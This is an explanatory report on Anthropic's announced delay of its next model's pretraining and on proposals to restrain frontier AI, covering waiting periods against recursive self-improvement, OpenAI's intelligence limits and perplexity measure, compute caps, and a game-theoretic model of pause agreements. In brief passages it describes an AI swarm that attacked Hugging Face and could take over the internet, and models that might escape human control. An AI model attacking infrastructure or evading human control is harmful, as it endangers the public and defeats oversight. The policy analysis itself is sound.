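The rise makes it unlikely that investors thought the delay would badly damage the company, but it doesn't show that they approved of it. The essay covered much more than the delay, and other news or general trading could have moved the price. The shares were also very volatile, having fallen to $73.85 on 25 November and then gained 24% by the last close before the essay. Investors who did react to the delay might have thought that Anthropic was far enough ahead to withstand it, or that new regulation would protect its position. A share price reflects expected profits, so it isn't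 evidence of whether the next model will be safe.

### Doubts about the delay

The first suspicion is that Anthropic gave up nothing by delaying. In the LessWrong discussion of StanislavKrym's post, a commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its time and chips for their later training, as it would have done anyway. The three models completed since July make this plausible. Jacob Young replied that using a public statement like this as cover for racing ahead would be egregious, and that someone would blow the whistle. Staff could expose a false start date, but they might find it harder to prove that a real delay matched what Anthropic already planned to do.

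The timing was convenient for Anthropic. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after the share sale, when the company already had the money. He wrote only that it had "recently decided" on the delay. Another commenter noted that the six weeks would end close to the opening of the new Congress, which Amodei wants to regulate the industry. This doesn't prove bad faith, since Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold, which would have been a reason to act at the same time. But a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford a delay more easily than one that urgently needs a new product.

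Some critics think Anthropic's real aim is to shape the law. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that incumbents would write rules suited to companies that can afford many lawyers, shutting others out. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) recounts in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Albergotti thought Anthropic's leaders were sincerely concerned.

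Amodei replies that the laws Anthropic supports exempt small companies. The legal publication Lawfare reports that he cites laws in California and New York that apply certain provisions only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the cost of compliance. Their complaint is a reason to write the exemptions carefully, but it is not evidence that the delay is insincere, since a company can benefit from a rule and still be right that it is needed.

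Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy itself, which is to lead the industry and set an example that others copy. Amodei accepts that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate", so the example isn't worth the extra speed. On this view, a six-week delay only slightly improves a bad strategy.

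RogerDearnaley, another LessWrong commenter, argues that continuing more slowly is rational for a company that trusts itself more than its rivals. He supposes that powerful AI has roughly an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60% if a competitor does. If Anthropic had an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good result would be 70%, and it would fall to 60% if only Anthropic stopped. If a delay raised Anthropic's figure to 84%, the overall chance would be better than 70% as long as Anthropic's chance of being first stayed above about 42%. These figures are guesses, and every developer can believe that it is the safest one, but the example shows how a company could sincerely favour a delay and reject a halt.

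Dearnaley also points out that moving researchers from capabilities to safety is a sacrifice. As in the two-developer example, a sacrifice is more convincing than a warning, provided that rivals can check it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could confirm what the company stopped and what it gave up by delaying.

The outcome in January is not yet known. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress, but Anthropic will judge that progress itself. If pretraining starts on schedule, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the safeguards were ready or the company was afraid of falling behind. An extension after another strong release by a rival would be better evidence of restraint, because the competitive risk of waiting would be greatest then.

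## Proposals for limits that bind every developer

Anthropic's delay applies only to Anthropic. In the essay announcing it, Amodei also asked for laws covering every frontier AI company, and OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits a few hours later. Amodei argued that a single company that broke the rules could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI's leaders argued that careful developers shouldn't fall behind careless ones.

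*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists a July letter from 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other AI companies among the calls that preceded OpenAI's proposal. With that many staff behind the letter, worry seems widespread inside the companies, but employees can't commit their employers to anything.

### A waiting period and a power to block

Amodei (2026) had published a three-step plan in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to admit embedded evaluators, as some banks do with government supervisors. He wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. And he wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

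He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. In his view, researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

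In November he turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) also summarises:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and a regulator can block the release, training or internal use of one that poses an unacceptable risk.
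3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. Safety work is exempt, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. A regulator can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of ability without safeguards to match.

The waiting period is aimed at full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. If AI systems could do this in almost no time, one generation could follow another within days unless developers had to wait. A 90-day wait would limit a line of models, each built by the one before, to about four generations a year, and would give researchers three months to study each model. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations a year.

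The rule limits how often models can improve, but not how much they improve each time. It applies only to models much more capable than earlier ones, so a company could try to avoid it by making many small improvements. Someone would have to decide when the small improvements added up to a large one.

### Limits on superintelligence

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

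The limit on intelligence goes further than most safety rules because it would apply even to a model that behaved perfectly. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control a model far beyond their understanding, however well its makers had aligned it. They want the nearest threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. Mint reported that Altman himself called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

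### A cap on computing power

Another approach is to limit the computation used in training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how an international agreement could do this. Governments would ban training runs above a certain size and require owners of large groups of AI chips to move them into monitored data centres. Devices on the chips would check that the chips were not being used for banned training. Officials would track new chips from the factory, and each country would let others verify its compliance.

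People could still use existing models. But the agreement would also have to restrict some research, because better training methods would let developers build a dangerous model without exceeding the cap on computation.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who measures | Who enforces | What ends the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a much stronger model to build its successor | Left open | A government agency | 60 to 90 days, unless the agency extends it |
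| Amodei's capability thresholds | Training and deployment | An agency or licensed testers | A regulator | Safeguards that match the model's ability |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Intelligence relative to people | Left open | Left open | Better monitoring at first, later also greater human abilities |
| Barnett's compute cap | The size of training runs | Chip monitors and inspectors | Governments, in extreme cases by force | Left open |

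### Is perplexity a good yardstick?

OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this and published the company's own scores as log-perplexity, the same quantity as the loss in a scaling law. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, and says he doesn't know what they will be.

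The score depends on the text used to test the model. InfoCom points out that OpenAI uses its own internal code, so outsiders can't check its figures. Scores also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. If two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. An agreement that stopped developers at 0.9 would apply only to the first model.

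Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token would solve this problem, as Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested. Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's code, with OpenAI's permission. It scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the scores are comparable because the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. But a developer that knows the text used in a shared test can influence its model's score, and under a limit it would want the model to look worse than it is.

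Gains after pretraining are a bigger difficulty. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the progress came from reasoning and other post-training. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's perplexity, they could have made nearly all of that progress without reaching the limit.

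Pachocki acknowledges these weaknesses and adds that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity may bring larger gains in ability, so a limit that looks cautious may still allow large gains. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he did not propose an initial limit or a date.

Perplexity could still give developers a definite number to agree on, and having one helped the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments cooperate. But those groups automatically lost their money if they missed the threshold, whereas a developer that passed an agreed limit might face no penalty. The limit would restrain developers only if somebody punished those who passed it.

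### Compute and capability tests

Computing power is easier to police because a large training run needs many chips and advance planning, so a government could refuse permission before the model exists. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while the finished model can run on only a few.

A compute cap loses its effect as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After three years, a model that takes 10^26 FLOPs to train today would need about a twenty-seventh of that at the low end of the range, and less than a two-hundred-thousandth at the high end. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap until it covered much smaller computers. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus, preferred perplexity to compute alone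 because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency.

Amodei favours capability thresholds, which come closest to measuring what people fear. But developers can run the most informative tests only once a model and its weights exist. Anthropic has also found that its tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Amodei suggests no values for his thresholds and would leave an agency to set them.

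These measures work best at different times, so a regulator would probably need all of them. It could use the planned amount of computation to decide which runs need permission. During pretraining, researchers can follow perplexity and stop if it falls faster than they expected. The regulator could then use capability tests to decide whether anyone may use the model. None of these measures would detect a hidden run, which is the main worry when developers are in rival countries.

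### Why time runs out during a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreed between two such countries. One leads, and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes about a tenth of the gap each month. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the simplest version of the model gives the time to catch up as:

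*T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)*

*G* is the size of the gap, *δ* is the share of it that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. Learning from the leader slows as the gap shrinks, because less remains to copy. If it is at first 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. Gan chose the numbers to give 12 months, following a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

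The leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year, but other kinds of one-sided restraint can backfire. Gan tested a rule resembling Amodei's waiting period, which makes the leader's researchers use a model from some months earlier. The rule lowered the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But with the follower racing, it raised the chance that either country caused one from 80% to 87%, because the leader slowed down late in development, when the danger was greatest, and the follower drew level. These figures assume that both countries' dangers end when one of them reaches the most advanced stage. If the follower's danger continues, the rule lowers the total risk from 99% to 97%. The result is a reason to apply a waiting period in both countries, but weak evidence against having one.

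Now suppose that both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. A country that starts cheating two years into the pause has sixteen times the computing power it had at the start, and can do research four times as fast. The gap between the countries' models hasn't changed, but the follower now needs only 5.7 months to close it.

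Gan then asks whether both countries would keep the agreement. In his example, joint restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1. If one country advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma unless there are inspections. If inspections catch the cheater in time, the two countries end up in a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

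As the time to respond gets shorter, inspectors have to work harder to maintain that 32% chance, and both countries pay for it.

| Months into the pause | Months left to respond | Monitoring cost to each country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

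Once the value falls below 1, both countries would rather race. In this example that happens after 18.9 months, although neither country has cheated.

The agreement holds only if monitoring deters cheating and costs each country less than it gains from cooperating. A country that catches its rival cheating must also be able to restart in time and prefer restarting to waiting. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If each country needs two months to restart, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. If both also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts 25.5 months.

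Agreements between similar rivals are harder to start. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, and relies on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. At Gan's baseline costs, an agreement with such a follower could never start.

### How far to trust the model

Gan says the payoffs are illustrative, so the 18.9-month figure is not a forecast. But the reason for the decline is persuasive, because it requires only that computing power keep growing while the models stay the same.

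The 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs the average result, but one that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, which should worry anyone relying on such an agreement. To reduce that chance to 10%, a country would need about six times as much monitoring at the start. By Gan's figures, this would cost each side about 5.2, more than three times what either gains from cooperating.

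A very dangerous race also makes the threat to restart less believable. When Gan uses the catastrophe risks from his simulations, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join a race with an 80% chance of catastrophe, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement holds only from then until month 10.4.

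The model may be too pessimistic because it treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat. Yet in the simulation, a leader that waited the full three years would still reach the most advanced stage first. If reaching that stage first is all that matters, the follower gains much less by cheating.

In the model, the time to respond shrinks because computing power grows, so an agreement to stop this growth would be a partial remedy. Countries would find such an agreement much harder to accept than a pause in training, because the same chips serve paying customers. They would also need to know where all the chips were.

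### Keeping the ability to stop

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, worries mainly that governments may decide to stop AI development only after they have lost the means to do so. He sorts the possible setbacks by how hard they would be to reverse.

Some obstacles to these limits would be almost impossible to undo. Nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient training method. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can't prove it has deleted every copy, because ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and a leading open model takes up only about a terabyte. The spread of chips to many small owners would also be difficult to reverse. But a government that refuses inspections today could accept them later.

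Barnett therefore wants governments to take steps now that would not themselves slow AI development. Under this proposal, governments would find out where existing chips are, require new ones to report their location, sell small buyers access to computers over the internet instead of chips, and keep advanced chip factories in a few countries. These steps are easier now than they will be later because most AI computing power is in relatively few data centres and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips.

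Barnett accepts that the point of no return is unknown and concludes that governments should be cautious. A critic can object that this argument for acting early applies equally well every year. His argument is convincing for measures that impose little burden, such as tracking chips. It is less convincing for restrictions on research, which he thinks would be necessary if a halt lasted more than a few months. Officials might have to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work, which would be a serious intrusion even if it affected few people.

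### Making restraint believable

A country or company that has stopped scaling still has to convince its rivals that it has. Barnett suggests that if states don't trust the monitoring devices, they could switch their chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This is the most reliable proof but also the most expensive, because they would lose the income from existing models too. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust.

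For companies, embedded evaluators could do something similar at lower cost. Publishing perplexity scores also helps, because it reveals information that a company would rather keep from its competitors. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to follow OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic may have had a legal reason to wait, because the restrictions on its public statements after the share sale last until 14 December. But Anthropic said in its prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", so rivals have reason to want better evidence than his essays.

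Publishing scores could reassure competitors during a pause but lead them to take fewer safety precautions during a race, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. It may be safer to show the scores to an evaluator who reports only whether a company has kept its promise.

### Competition law and capture

Companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Competition law generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting what they sell, and an agreement to delay new models could look like an attempt to keep prices high. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law that required every company to wait would avoid this problem because companies wouldn't need a private agreement. Each company can also delay its own models without consulting anyone.

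Asking for laws raises the suspicion that large companies want rules that protect them. Start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam made this complaint about Amodei's essay and also called the regulator its single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he said that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave but says nothing about the officials who could switch it off.

Anthropic had answered part of this in June, when it proposed rules for a narrow group of companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOPs and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A typical start-up would be exempt. But as training gets cheaper, an exempt company may become able to build a dangerous model. Anthropic proposed reviewing the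 criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing the compute threshold with a measure of capability.

Amodei's plan would also let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum, and companies that obeyed federal law would still be liable for harm caused by their negligence. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both provisions. They would provide a check if the regulator became too friendly with the industry, but they would do less to restrain a regulator that blocked too much, as regulators tend to.

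Large companies can also capture rules by weakening them. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, since their leaders believe in what they are building and stand to gain a lot from it.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some safety experts believe his plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. The Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would avoid arguments about when to loosen a limit, but officials would still need one of the same imperfect measures to decide which models it covered.

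### Where governments stand

The US government has so far preferred promises to law. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but compliance is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Altman thinks a discussion of perplexity could advance the accord's aim of setting common standards. An outside auditor could at least confirm whether a company had paused, but a voluntary accord couldn't make a company pause.

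Congress may become more interested in binding rules. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Democrats will take control in January 2027. As of early December, Amodei still described his principles as "an early outline", and the Sanders–Casar bill was a proposal. Amodei also supports three bills on chips: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Whether federal law would stop states from making their own rules is unresolved. A 2025 attempt would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Mowshowitz writes that newer versions at least offer something in return.

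Talks between the United States and China have made less progress. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel. It could help keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't require either country to limit training or admit inspectors. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today, though they might if they came to see inspections as the only way to avoid a catastrophic race.

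Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. In Gan's model, this combination could help or hurt an agreement. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would extend the time it needs to catch up from 12 months to 13.5, giving the leader longer to respond to cheating. But a follower that expects to do badly in a race has more to gain by cheating and less to gain from an agreement that preserves its weaker position. In Gan's example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months if the leader would win half of control in a race, but only 10.8 months if it would win 55%.
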